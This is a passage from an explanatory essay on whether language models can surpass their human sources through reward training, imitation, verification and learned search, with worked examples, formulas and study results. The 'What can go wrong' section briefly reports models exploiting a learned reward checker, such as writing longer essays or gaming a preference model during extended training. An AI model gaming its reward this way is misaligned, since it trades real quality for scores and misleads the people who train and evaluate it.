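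Guo and colleagues blame the small number of examples. Further training brought the finished R1 up to 79.8 per cent, and R1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero. But on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, R1 scored 78.8 per cent, below R1-Zero's 88.1 per cent. Several things changed between the two models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of human style.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

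Reward training can take a model beyond its usual performance because it's often easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. A hard sudoku may take an hour of false starts to fill in, but a finished grid takes only a minute to check, since each row, column and box just has to contain every digit once. A developer can write a program to do this check without anyone knowing how to solve the puzzle.

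Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. One way to measure it is to compare the accuracy of all a model's answers with the accuracy of those that pass a check. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 60 are right. If a check keeps 50 of the 100, and 40 of those are right, accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent, a gap of 20 percentage points. A check that kept 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones would be no better than choosing at random, and training on the answers it kept would not make the model more accurate.

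The gap can be large even when the checker is another language model. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model to judge another's solutions to school math problems. They generated 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one the judge scored highest. A model with 6 billion parameters whose answers were chosen this way did slightly better than a model with 175 billion that answered once.

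Later researchers combined this idea with STaR in a method called V-STaR. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), STaR throws away wrong solutions, while V-STaR uses both right and wrong ones to train a checker. V-STaR improved accuracy on tests of mathematics and programming by 4 to 17 per cent. Part of that gain may come from a better solver, because the method improves the solver along with the checker.

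A model that checks itself gets less help. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Yuda Song and colleagues had language models rate their own answers, then measured how much accuracy improved when they favoured the highly rated ones. With some ways of checking, models with more pretraining gained more relative to their room for improvement. That is encouraging for the laboratories, because a better imitator would then also be better at judging its own answers. But there was almost no gain on factual questions, where checking an answer can require the same fact as producing it. To check a proposed birth date for an obscure composer, for example, a model needs the correct date.

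In mathematics, checking a number against an answer key is trivial, but judging a proof written in ordinary language can require as much understanding as writing it. Guo and colleagues left proofs out of their training questions for this reason. AlphaProof avoids the problem by writing its proofs in Lean.

This difference matters for whether AI can surpass people. An answer key can reward only results that somebody already knows. The skill a model gains from it may still carry over to an unsolved problem, but confirming a new answer requires another method, such as a proof checker.

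### Training on a model's own output

Reward training makes a model learn from text it wrote itself, which can make the model worse if nothing checks the text. Suppose a fact appears on average once in every 1,000 sentences, and an old model reproduces this frequency perfectly. If a developer trains a new model on 1,000 of the old model's sentences, there is about a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the fact. In that case, the new model cannot learn it, and neither can any later models that learn only from the new one. Repeating this process removes more and more of the rare material, and any errors the models add can accumulate.

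In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on text the previous one had written. Successive versions became worse at predicting real text, and their writing became repetitive and eventually nonsensical. The researchers called this decline model collapse. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) still includes it among the risks of generated data.

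Shumailov's experiment tested models that learn from unfiltered model output, so it does not show that AI will stop improving once the supply of human text runs out, as some people concluded. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in each round of training, performance fell only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models collapsed when new data replaced the old data each time, but did not keep getting worse when the new data was added to all the earlier data, including the original human text.

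Checking a model's solutions before training on them adds information that the model did not have. Suppose that 60 per cent of the solutions are correct. If a developer trains a new model on all of them, 40 per cent of its training set will be wrong. Now suppose a checker accepts every correct solution and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Of every 100 solutions, it will keep 60 correct ones and about two wrong ones, so the new training set will be about 97 per cent correct. The model produced every solution in both sets, but the second set also reflects the checker's information about which ones are correct.

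Checking doesn't prevent every loss that collapse causes. If a model solves a type of problem by one method 95 times out of 100 and by an unusual method the other five, both can pass the check, but the usual one supplies nearly all the examples. Schulman sees a similar loss in current models. According to Zhang, he said that models trained with reinforcement learning keep reusing the same themes and character names when they write stories. Losing unusual methods could make discovery harder, since one of them may be the only one that works on a new problem.

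Developers now also train models on generated reasoning before the reward stage. In the same conversation, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that training on large amounts of synthetic reasoning takes a model about 80 per cent of the way to its final performance, and reinforcement learning then refines it. This is one developer's estimate, but it fits the finding that models gain more from reward when they already have good reasoning habits.

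### What can go wrong

The approach depends on rewarding the right things. Zelikman and colleagues had trouble with this because their multiple-choice questions had only five options, so a model could often guess the answer. If a model reasons its way to the right answer 10 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses, it will also guess correctly in 18 per cent of attempts, and nearly two-thirds of the rewarded attempts will contain bad reasoning. When the researchers sampled more varied attempts, they got more right answers with wrong reasoning, and training on these made the model worse. DeepSeek's science questions were also multiple choice, with four to eight options, but its algorithm could partly correct for lucky guesses by comparing many attempts.

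If the checker is itself a neural network, the model may also learn to exploit its mistakes. If a checker tends to give long essays high marks, for example, training will produce longer essays whether or not they are better. Guo and colleagues therefore used only fixed rules to reward R1-Zero's reasoning. They had no such rules for general conversation, so they trained R1 with a learned measure of human preferences. They used this measure only in the last 400 of R1's final 1,700 training steps, because longer training led the model to exploit it. They say that tasks nobody can score reliably, such as writing, remain an open challenge.

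To learn from reward, a model needs many chances to practise as well as a correct check. The podcast essay on the laboratories' bet argues that a task must be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from exactly the same starting point. A thousand copies of a model can work on a thousand copies of the same program, but they can't all repeatedly test the same checkout page on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. A developer can build imitation websites instead, but this takes a lot of work. The essay suggests this is one reason models have improved more slowly at using computers than at programming, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through.

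The reward also gives very little information about why an attempt succeeded. A long attempt may contain more than 100,000 tokens, and the algorithm gives the same advantage to all of them, including those in wrong turns the model later corrected. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, contrasts this with AlphaGo's search, which provides a better choice at every move. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that learning from the final result alone was like sucking supervision through a straw. He called reinforcement learning terrible, but said everything before it was much worse.

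Millidge thinks the sparse signal can also be an advantage. A model imitating a worked solution has to match every word, including many that have nothing to do with why the solution works. A reward for the right answer doesn't depend on the wording. Over many attempts, helpful steps will appear more often in the successes than in the failures, while the effects of irrelevant choices will tend to cancel out.

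## How far a pure imitator can exceed the people it imitates

Reward training builds on what a model has already learned by imitating people, so it matters how far imitation alone can go. An imitator can outperform any one of the people it learned from, and theory and experiments show fairly precisely when this happens. They give much less support to the idea that it could outperform all of those people combined.

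### Five ways to beat a teacher

Cunningham describes five ways an imitator can exceed the people it imitates. The simplest is by averaging out noise. People give different answers to the same question, so a model that always gives the average answer will have a smaller error than a typical person. The forum post *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* illustrates this with a competition at a fair in 1906, where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198, an error of less than 1 per cent. With that many guesses, though, somebody probably came closer.

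Specialisation helps because people mostly write about what they know. A model that predicts the usual answer to a question about rivers is mostly predicting what hydrologists write, and for beetles, what entomologists write. For the same reason, it will answer a question about star signs like an astrologer. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 what Virgos are like, it gave him a straightforward list of traits.

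Interpolation means combining what different people recorded. Cunningham's formal example works like this gardening problem. A row of tomatoes yields 15 kilograms with fertiliser and extra water. One gardener also tried leaving out the fertiliser and got 9 kilograms, while another tried leaving out the extra water and got 11. Neither knows the yield with both left out. A model trained on both gardeners' notes that assumes the two effects add up will subtract the losses of 6 and 4 from 15 and answer 5 kilograms, which is correct if that assumption holds.

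A model may also have better priors than people, meaning better assumptions about what patterns to expect. It could then find a cycle that astronomers had missed in their own records, such as Brahe's observations of Mars. Cunningham knows of no clear case of a language model doing this, but he cites research going back to the 1950s in which simple statistical formulas beat experts at clinical judgements based on a few measurements.

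His last mechanism is tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't explain. Many people can recognise a persuasive speech but can't write one. If a model learns to predict their judgements accurately, a developer can use it to search for the speech they would rate highest. In one experiment he cites, people preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time, though he notes that the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted. This mechanism goes beyond pure imitation because a developer has to add the search.

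| Mechanism | What it needs | Highest grade Cunningham thinks it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Errors that differ and cancel out | Strong (beats the best individual) |
| Specialisation | People who write mostly about what they know | Strong |
| Interpolation | Records that fit together | Super-strong (beats the best person on each question) |
| Priors | Better assumptions than people's | Super-strong |
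| Tacit knowledge | Good predictions of people's judgements, and a search | Super-strong |

Averaging people's answers to a question can sometimes give a better answer than the best person would, but it can't help when everyone lacks the relevant knowledge.

An imitator can also do worse than the people it imitates. If they write down only some of what they have observed, the model will usually be worse than they are on what they left out. And if they write about every subject, whether or not they know much about it, Cunningham expects the model to learn something like their average opinion, which is worse than a specialist's in the specialist's field.

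### The average answer and the most common answer

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when removing noise is enough. They use "transcendence" for the case in which a model trained only to imitate a set of experts scores higher than the best of them. In their theory there are *k* experts, and expert *i* gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability $f_i(y\mid x)$. For each training example, one expert answers, chosen at random with every expert equally likely. A model with unlimited data that minimises the cross-entropy loss will then learn the average of the experts' probabilities:

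$$\hat f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

Let *R*(*f*) be the average score of someone who answers according to *f*. A model that answers like each expert an equal share of the time will score the average of their scores, and an average can't be higher than the largest number in it:

$$R(\hat f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le \max_i R(f_i)$$

This is the whole proof of the paper's Proposition 1. If three experts score 70, 60 and 50 per cent, a perfect imitator of the group scores 60. An imitator like this may beat the typical expert but never the best one.

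The result applies when the model draws its answers in proportion to the probabilities it has learned. Developers can instead make the model favour its most probable answers more strongly by lowering a setting called the temperature, and the training is still pure imitation. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/*τ*, where *τ* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and four wrong answers 0.1 each, the right answer's probability rises to 0.9 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.997 at 0.25. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives its most probable answer, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

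Zhang and colleagues prove that the model can beat every expert at a low enough temperature if and only if it would beat them by always choosing the most probable answer. That depends on how the experts make mistakes.

| | Scattered errors | A shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' answers to every question | 60% right, 10% for each of four wrong answers | 40% right, 60% for the same wrong answer |
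| Each expert's score | 60% | 40% |
| Imitator at ordinary temperature | 60% | 40% |
| Imitator that gives the most probable answer | 100% | 0% |

People often make the same mistakes. If a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, many people will say the ball costs 10p, although it costs 5p. A model that answered by taking a vote among them would be wrong more consistently. One commenter on the post about the ox objected that bias rather than noise might explain most of the limits on human reasoning.

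When people's errors are random, voting can make a model much more accurate than the people it imitates. Suppose that ten experts each know one of ten subjects and guess among four options on the other nine. Each scores 32.5 per cent overall. On any question, one expert knows the answer and the other nine spread their guesses evenly, so the right answer gets 32.5 per cent of the probability and each wrong one gets 22.5 per cent. A model that imitates all ten but always gives the most probable answer would score 100 per cent. Such a model can even beat a single teacher who knows the right answers but sometimes makes random mistakes.

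### Learning chess from weaker players

Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters on games people played on the website Lichess in 2023. One model's training games came only from players rated up to 1000, another's from players rated up to 1300 and a third's from players rated up to 1500. The models processed each game as a list of moves and learned to predict the next character. The training data didn't include the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board.

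The researchers then had each model play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program, at each temperature they tested. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. This was a large improvement for the first model, since a player with a 500-point advantage should score about 95 per cent against their opponent. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

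The gains came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. One would expect this if weaker players often choose reasonable moves but occasionally make terrible ones, and different players blunder in different ways.

The third model's failure also fits the theory. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is a bit like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 differs from one rated 2000 in more than random mistakes. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the players in the third model's training set chose less varied moves. The researchers could not make this comparison for most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique.

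That uniqueness also means the model can't succeed only by counting votes. After about 15 moves, it will usually face a position that isn't in its training set, so it has to identify which training positions are relevant. This requires some generalisation, but Zhang and colleagues write that they found no evidence of new abstract reasoning, "but just denoising of errors". The models were also much weaker than good human players. Even at the lowest temperature, the first model chose Stockfish's preferred move only 30 per cent of the time.

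### Combining what different people know

The proof that an imitator can't beat its best teacher assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Real writers choose their subjects, and this can let a model beat all of them without lowering the temperature. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly and 30 per cent of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer does the reverse. If a test covers both subjects equally, each of them scores 60 per cent. The imitator's score depends on who wrote the text:

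| Share of the text on each subject written by the person who knows it | Imitator's score |
|---|---|
| 80% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 20% | 42% |

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection. For two experts *a* and *b*, they prove that an imitator can beat both only if

$$E\big[(r_a-r_b)(g_a-g_b)\big]>0$$

where $r_a$ is expert *a*'s expected score on a question and $g_a$ is the share of the training answers to that question that come from *a*. In other words, the better expert on a question also has to be the one who tends to write about it. In the table, this holds only in the first row.

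To test these ideas, the researchers made up facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could have read them before. They gave simulated experts different subsets of the facts, had them write short paragraphs, and trained GPT-2 on those paragraphs. When each expert knew only 20 per cent of the facts and made random errors on the rest, a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. When the experts wrote mostly about their specialities, accuracy approached 100 per cent, even though each knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts.

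In both experiments, somebody knew each answer. The researchers then asked questions that no single expert could answer, like the one about the journey in Janus's example of the two diaries. For example, they might ask who is mayor of the town where a composer was born, when one expert knows the composer's birthplace and another knows the town's mayor.

The experiment trained a language model with a billion parameters on 80,000 examples of such combined facts, each known to a single expert. The model learned the separate facts almost perfectly, but it answered only 34 per cent of the new combined questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple shortcut based on which people and places often appear together. Rewording the paragraphs in various ways raised the model's score to 37 per cent. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact before answering, it got more than 60 per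 cent right.

These results support Cunningham's claim that an imitator can answer questions no individual can, but they also show that a model can know two facts and still fail to combine them. Writing out the steps helps because it splits a question that nobody can answer into two that somebody can. Inferring a mayor's name from two known facts is much easier than developing a new scientific theory, and Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", in which a model would acquire an ability that none of the experts had.

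### Imitation over many steps

An imitator can have all the right knowledge and still do badly on a long task. A model that learns to drive by copying a careful driver sees few examples of how to recover after drifting towards a ditch. One small error can take it into a situation its teacher never demonstrated, where it is likely to make another error.

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed how bad this can get. Suppose a task has *H* steps worth one point each, and the imitator makes the wrong choice in a fraction *ε* of the situations its expert meets. It will make about *εH* mistakes, each of which could cost it up to *H* points. Its total score can therefore fall below the expert's by roughly

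$$\varepsilon H^2$$

With an error rate of one in 1,000, the worst-case loss is 10 points out of 100 on a task of 100 steps, and all 1,000 points on a task of 1,000 steps. In the worst case, as in LeCun's argument about compounding errors, a model never recovers once it has gone wrong. Later methods reduced the problem by letting the learner act and asking the expert what to do in the situations the learner reached.

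Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that copying recorded demonstrations works better than this analysis suggests. They studied learners that minimise the logarithmic loss, the same kind of loss that developers use in pretraining. Suppose the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, and the learner is choosing among *M* possible policies, one of which is the expert's. After *n* complete demonstrations, the learner's shortfall is at most on the order of

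$$\frac{R\,\ln M}{n}$$

where *R* is the largest possible total reward. The number of steps doesn't appear. If there are a million possible policies, about 1,400 demonstrations bring the shortfall down to the order of 1 per cent of the total reward, whether a task takes 100 steps or 10,000. If each step is worth a point, *R* grows with the length of the task, but the shortfall then grows only in proportion to the length and not to its square.

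Foster and colleagues found the predicted pattern when they trained imitators to control a simulated walking robot and to play an Atari game. In simplified experiments with language, performance was also largely independent of length, though the results were less clear. The assumptions fit human text less well than they fit a robot, because writers do not always continue the same passage in the same way. When an expert's choices are partly random and each step is worth a point, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the imitator's shortfall below a fixed number of points can grow with the square of the length.

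All of these results limit how much worse an imitator might perform than its expert, but not how much better. Foster and colleagues do not assume that the expert is the best possible performer, so their mathematics allows for an imitator that makes fewer slips than its expert.

### Strong students of weak teachers

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a case in which the student was far more capable than its teacher. They trained a small language model on correct answers to a task and used it to label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on the correct answers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives their measure of success, the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

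$$\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct answers}-\text{teacher's score}}$$

If a teacher scores 60 per cent, and a larger student model scores 72 per cent when trained on the teacher's answers and 80 per cent when trained on correct answers, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60 per cent of the gap. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, a student at about the level of GPT-4, trained by a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, recovered a substantial part of the gap. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation.

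*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) summarises later theory on why a student trained to match its teacher's labels may not copy the teacher's mistakes. A student can surpass its teacher if it is unable to fit those mistakes, and the improvement tends to be larger when the two disagree more. For example, if a weak teacher marks film reviews as negative whenever they contain "terrible" or "terribly", a student that understands the reviews may find it easier to learn which ones are negative than to learn to mislabel "terribly good" ones. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether the student needs to be the more capable model. In one of its settings, teacher and student are models of the same kind, but the student sees too few labelled examples to reproduce the teacher exactly.

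The effect isn't reliable. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that the strong model often did worse than its weak teachers when the data changed between training and testing. Their remedy uses several weak teachers and learns which to rely on. It beat the alternatives they tested by more than 30 per cent on data that differed from the training data.

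Weak-to-strong generalisation is good evidence that a model can do better than the labels it learns from, but weak evidence that imitation can make a model more capable than people. The large model had already learned a great deal from human text before it was trained on the small model's labels, and the labels may mainly have affected which of its existing abilities it used.

### Whether a model can contain more than its data

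People sometimes argue that no imitator can go beyond its teachers because a model cannot contain more than its data. Information theory has a precise result that sounds like this, called the data-processing inequality. Let *X* be the truth about some subject, *D* the records from which a model learns, and *Z* the trained model. If training uses no other source of information about *X*, then

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;D)$$

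where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. Suppose someone looks at the records first and then at the model. The records provide *I*(*X*;*D*) of information about the truth, and the model then adds nothing, because everything it knows about the truth came from them. Looking at the model first and then at the records has to give the same total, so the model alone can't provide more than *I*(*X*;*D*).

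The inequality compares a model with its records, not with the people who wrote them. In the earlier example, the two gardeners' notes together contain information that each gardener lacks, so a model trained on both sets can know more than either gardener. The inequality does prevent a model from learning facts that left no trace in its data, or from learning more about the world by training on its own unchecked output. For example, Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on its own judgements of whether a fixed set of replies met the users' requirements. The model accepted fewer replies each time, until it was rejecting nearly all of them.

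They argue that a checker can break this limit by adding information from outside. A laboratory measurement clearly adds information, but a program that checks arithmetic does not if the model's training text already includes the rules of arithmetic. The answer to every multiplication follows from those rules, so by the definition of mutual information the checker adds none, though it can still help a model that keeps getting the answer wrong.

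Games raise the same problem. The rules of noughts and crosses fit in a few sentences, and anyone with enough patience can use them to work out the best move in every position. AlphaZero did something similar for chess and Go, though the moves it found were very strong rather than perfect. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that classical information theory would count almost none of this as new information, because the rules and a short learning algorithm determine the result. The paper attributes this to the theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could immediately work out everything that follows from the rules, but people and AI models can't.

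They propose a measure for observers with limited computing power. Among all the programs that can run within a time limit *T*, it selects the program *P* with the smallest value of

$$|P|+E\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

In this formula, *X* is the data, the first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. The length of the selected program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure the observer can learn from the data. The second term measures what still looks random to the observer.

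To show that computation can create structure, researchers trained language models to predict what a row of 64 black and white cells would look like after 48 updates. A fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. All the possible rules are equally short, but the models mastered one almost immediately, made no progress on another, and kept learning more about a third as the researchers gave them more computing power.

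Another experiment tests Yudkowsky's argument that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. A simple program generated sequences of eight symbols, using a table of the probability of each symbol following another. The researchers showed the model part of the table and hid the rest. To predict well, the model had to use the visible part and estimate the hidden part by tracking which symbols had followed which, and it learned to do both. The program had the whole table and never had to estimate anything, so the model had learned a skill that its source did not use.

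This shows that training can find such abilities, at least in a small artificial case. Whether it does depends on how hard they are to find. In a harder version, the model had to work out hidden cells from the row they produced a few updates later. The computing power it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if it had to consider every combination. Finzi and colleagues also warn that a model can learn a lot of structure that is useless for a particular task.

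## What written reasoning leaves out

A model can learn only what left some trace in its training data, so it matters how much of their thinking people record. Mathematicians publish their proofs but rarely the failed attempts that came first, and a good mechanic may never have written anything down. Researchers disagree about how much of this missing material a model can infer.

### A proof and the search that found it

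A problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how much a proof can leave out. It starts with a finite set of points, no three in a straight line. A line passes through one of the points and rotates clockwise around it until it touches another. It then rotates around that point until it touches another, and so on forever. Contestants had to show that, with the right starting point and line, the line will rotate around every point infinitely many times.

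There is a short proof for an odd number of points. An arrow on the line gives it a left and a right side, and we start it with equally many points on each. When the line switches to a new point, that point leaves one side and the old one joins the same side, so the sides stay equal. After half a turn, the line is parallel to its starting position. Only one line in that direction passes through a point and divides the others equally, so the line is back where it started, with its arrow reversed. Every other point has therefore changed sides. A point can change sides only if the line touches it, so the line has rotated around every point, and it will do so again in each later half turn.

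The proof needs no advanced mathematics, yet *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) reports that only a handful of the more than 600 contestants solved the problem. The mathematician Terence Tao invited people to solve it together in the comments on a blog (*Minipolymath3 project*, 2011), and those comments include their false starts.

| Time | Suggestion | What happened to it |
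|---|---|---|
| 8:08 | Remove the outermost points, solve the rest, then work outwards | The line kept switching between layers, and nobody could keep track of it |
| 8:17 | A triangle with a point in the middle looks like a counterexample | The participant had pictured a line extending in only one direction |
| 8:27 | Some line always splits the points almost equally | Someone agreed, but asked "How could this help us?" |
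| 8:39 | Treat the process as a rule for moving between pairs of points, ignoring the geometry | Others found rules of this kind for which the claim is false |
| 8:47 | The number of points on each side never changes | Another participant offered a counterexample, which turned out to be a miscount |
| 9:14 | Combine the equal split with the unchanging numbers | This solved the problem |

The proof's opening idea had been on the page for 47 minutes before anyone turned it into a solution. Martin and Pease classified the comments by main purpose in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013). A third gave examples or counterexamples, 20 per cent made conjectures, 14 per cent proposed ways to prove the result and 10 per cent introduced new concepts. The rest were mostly clarifications and friendly remarks. Martin and Pease counted 174 comments from 27 people, though *Argumentation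 theory for mathematical argument* (2018) gives the number of comments as 147.

### The missing search

Xiang and colleagues use the same problem to argue that models trained on published solutions don't see how people find them. They describe the process as

$$q \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_K \to (s_1,\dots,s_n,a)$$

where *q* is the question, the *z*'s are the thoughts that led to a solution, the *s*'s are the steps of the written solution and *a* is the answer. Textbooks usually contain the question, the steps and the answer. In school algebra this leaves out very little, because the steps on the page are the ones a person takes. But the proof above opens by dividing the points equally, and there is no obvious reason to do that until one knows how the proof ends.

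They compare this with the benefit of a chain of thought. For example, they asked for the value of

$$\frac{(x^2-1)(x+1)}{x^3-x}-\frac{1}{x}$$

when *x* is π. The first fraction simplifies to (*x* + 1)/*x*, so the answer is 1. GPT-4o and Claude never got this right when they answered immediately, but writing out the steps made models much more capable. According to Xiang and colleagues, a model that has to write the first line of a difficult proof straight away is in a similar position. It needs room to search for the steps, just as it needs room to work through the steps before giving an answer. They call the written search a "Meta Chain-of-Thought".

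A model that has seen only finished solutions may also have little practice at giving up on a bad idea. If a problem has eight plausible approaches and only one works, a model that picks one at random and sticks with it will succeed one time in eight. A model that can recognise a failed approach and try another has a 50% chance of finding the right one within four attempts.

Xiang and colleagues' evidence includes results on competition problems graded by difficulty. Most models wrote solutions about as long as people's. OpenAI's o1 models did too on the easiest problems, but they wrote far more on harder ones, where their lead in accuracy over most other models also grew. This fits the idea that the o1 models were writing out a search, but it doesn't prove it, since long answers can also contain a lot of repetition, as the researchers found in advanced reasoning models.

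One proposal is to train models on complete searches, including the abandoned branches. STaR kept the reasoning that ended in a right answer. The proposed method would run a search until it found a solution that passed a check, then train the model to write out the whole search followed by the solution.

Some written records already show people searching for answers. Martin and Pease borrow a distinction between the "frontstage" of mathematics, which consists of finished papers and textbooks, and the "backstage", where people make guesses and mistakes. The backstage has become more visible online. By 2013 the question-and-answer site MathOverflow had hosted about 40,000 conversations between research mathematicians, and in 37 per cent of those that Martin and Pease sampled, somebody acknowledged an error. Programmers' records of changes to their code also show many mistakes alongside their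 corrections. Training data from the web will therefore include people changing their minds, but far less often than they do in private.

### Knowledge that people cannot write down

Most records also leave out what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. Cyclists, for example, stay upright by steering in the direction they are falling, but most couldn't explain this to a learner. Scientists rely on tacit knowledge too. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser, and found that none had managed it from written sources alone. The successful ones had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser.

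A model can learn some tacit knowledge from people's choices without anyone explaining it, as Cunningham's example of the persuasive speech showed, but only if somebody records the choices. A doctor's notes might give a diagnosis without mentioning that the patient's way of walking suggested it, and a model can't learn to recognise the walk from those notes.

Recording a skill is especially hard when a person has to demonstrate it through a machine. Developers often train a model to control a robot by having it imitate a person who operates the robot remotely. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) chose three tasks at which this method fails: moving a plate of eight small tomatoes without spilling them, passing a marker pen from one hand to the other and standing it upright, and pouring wine into a glass that the robot was holding. Operators using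 virtual-reality controllers succeeded at most once in ten attempts at each task.

The operators could still say what went wrong, such as the plate tilting too far. Song and colleagues had an AI coding agent turn a description of each task into a program that blocked or softened risky commands, then revise the program after studying recordings of the attempts. With this help, operators succeeded 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Robots trained on the resulting recordings succeeded 60 to 70 per cent of the time while still using the protective program.

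A system can learn to do something its operators could not demonstrate, if they can describe the failures or a program can detect them. But the operators found these tasks difficult because of the controls. Most people can carry a plate of tomatoes with their own hands, so the experiment shows that the controls were a poor way to record human skill, not that a robot surpassed it.

### Methods learned from examples

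A model might get arithmetic questions right by remembering the answers, or by learning a method and applying it to new numbers. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, investigated this by estimating which training documents had affected a model's answers. The direct way to measure a document's effect is to train the model again without it, but doing this for millions of documents would be impossibly expensive. They instead used an approximation:

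$$I(x)=-\nabla f(\theta)^{T}H^{-1}\nabla L(x,\theta)$$

Here *f* is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its answer, and *L* is its loss on document *x*. The last factor, with the minus sign, is the direction in which training on the document pushes the model's parameters θ. *H*⁻¹ adjusts for how easily the parameters can move in each direction without making the model worse at predicting everything else. The first factor measures how that move changes the probability of the answer. A high score means the document made the answer more likely.

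The researchers tested two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. The researchers scored 5 million documents by their influence on the models' responses, then looked for the answer to each question in the 500 most influential documents.

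| Questions whose answer appeared in those documents | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

Other documents in the sample contained the answers to some of the mathematical steps, but they had little influence. A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence others with different numbers, and many of the most influential documents gave the formula for a slope or a program that calculated it. For the larger model, such documents ranked in the top 100 for all 20 slope questions. Code and pages from StackExchange's question-and-answer sites were also much more common among the influential documents than chance would predict.

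This is good evidence that the models had learned methods, at least for these questions. But Ruis and colleagues examined only a small sample of the training data, and they acknowledge that it might have missed the most influential documents. They think this is unlikely, partly because the influential documents they did find were so relevant. The questions were also easy, and people had written the methods down in full, so the study does not show whether models can work out the search that a writer omitted.

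### Learning to check and backtrack

Reward training can teach a model to search even when no one demonstrates searching during that training, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's growing use of checks suggested. Gandhi and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama on the number game Countdown and showed which existing habits help. In Countdown, a player could make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

That line doesn't show how anyone found it. A player might notice that 32 is 8 × 4 and look for a way to make 8, which is called backward chaining. Gandhi and colleagues also looked for subgoal setting (dividing a problem into smaller ones), verification (checking a result) and backtracking (abandoning a failed approach). They used GPT-4o-mini to count these behaviours in the models' answers.

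The two models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, each had 3 billion parameters and started with similarly low scores. Both received 250 steps of reward training, and after about 30 steps Qwen began to write much longer answers and became more accurate. Qwen finished with a score of about 60 per cent, and Llama with 30 per cent. Before training, Qwen had shown more of all four behaviours than Llama. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rarely backtracked.

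Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples that helped Llama to catch up. The researchers also tested whether filler would do the same.

| What Llama saw before reward training | Result after reward training |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| An empty chain of thought, or meaningless filler as long as the real examples | About 30–35% |
| Examples of all four behaviours | About as good as Qwen, or better |
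| The same behaviours, but only in solutions with wrong answers | As good as with correct solutions |

Llama needed examples of what to do when an attempt fails, and longer output alone didn't help. Reward training then kept the habits that worked best in this game. In a model that had learned all four habits, it strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two.

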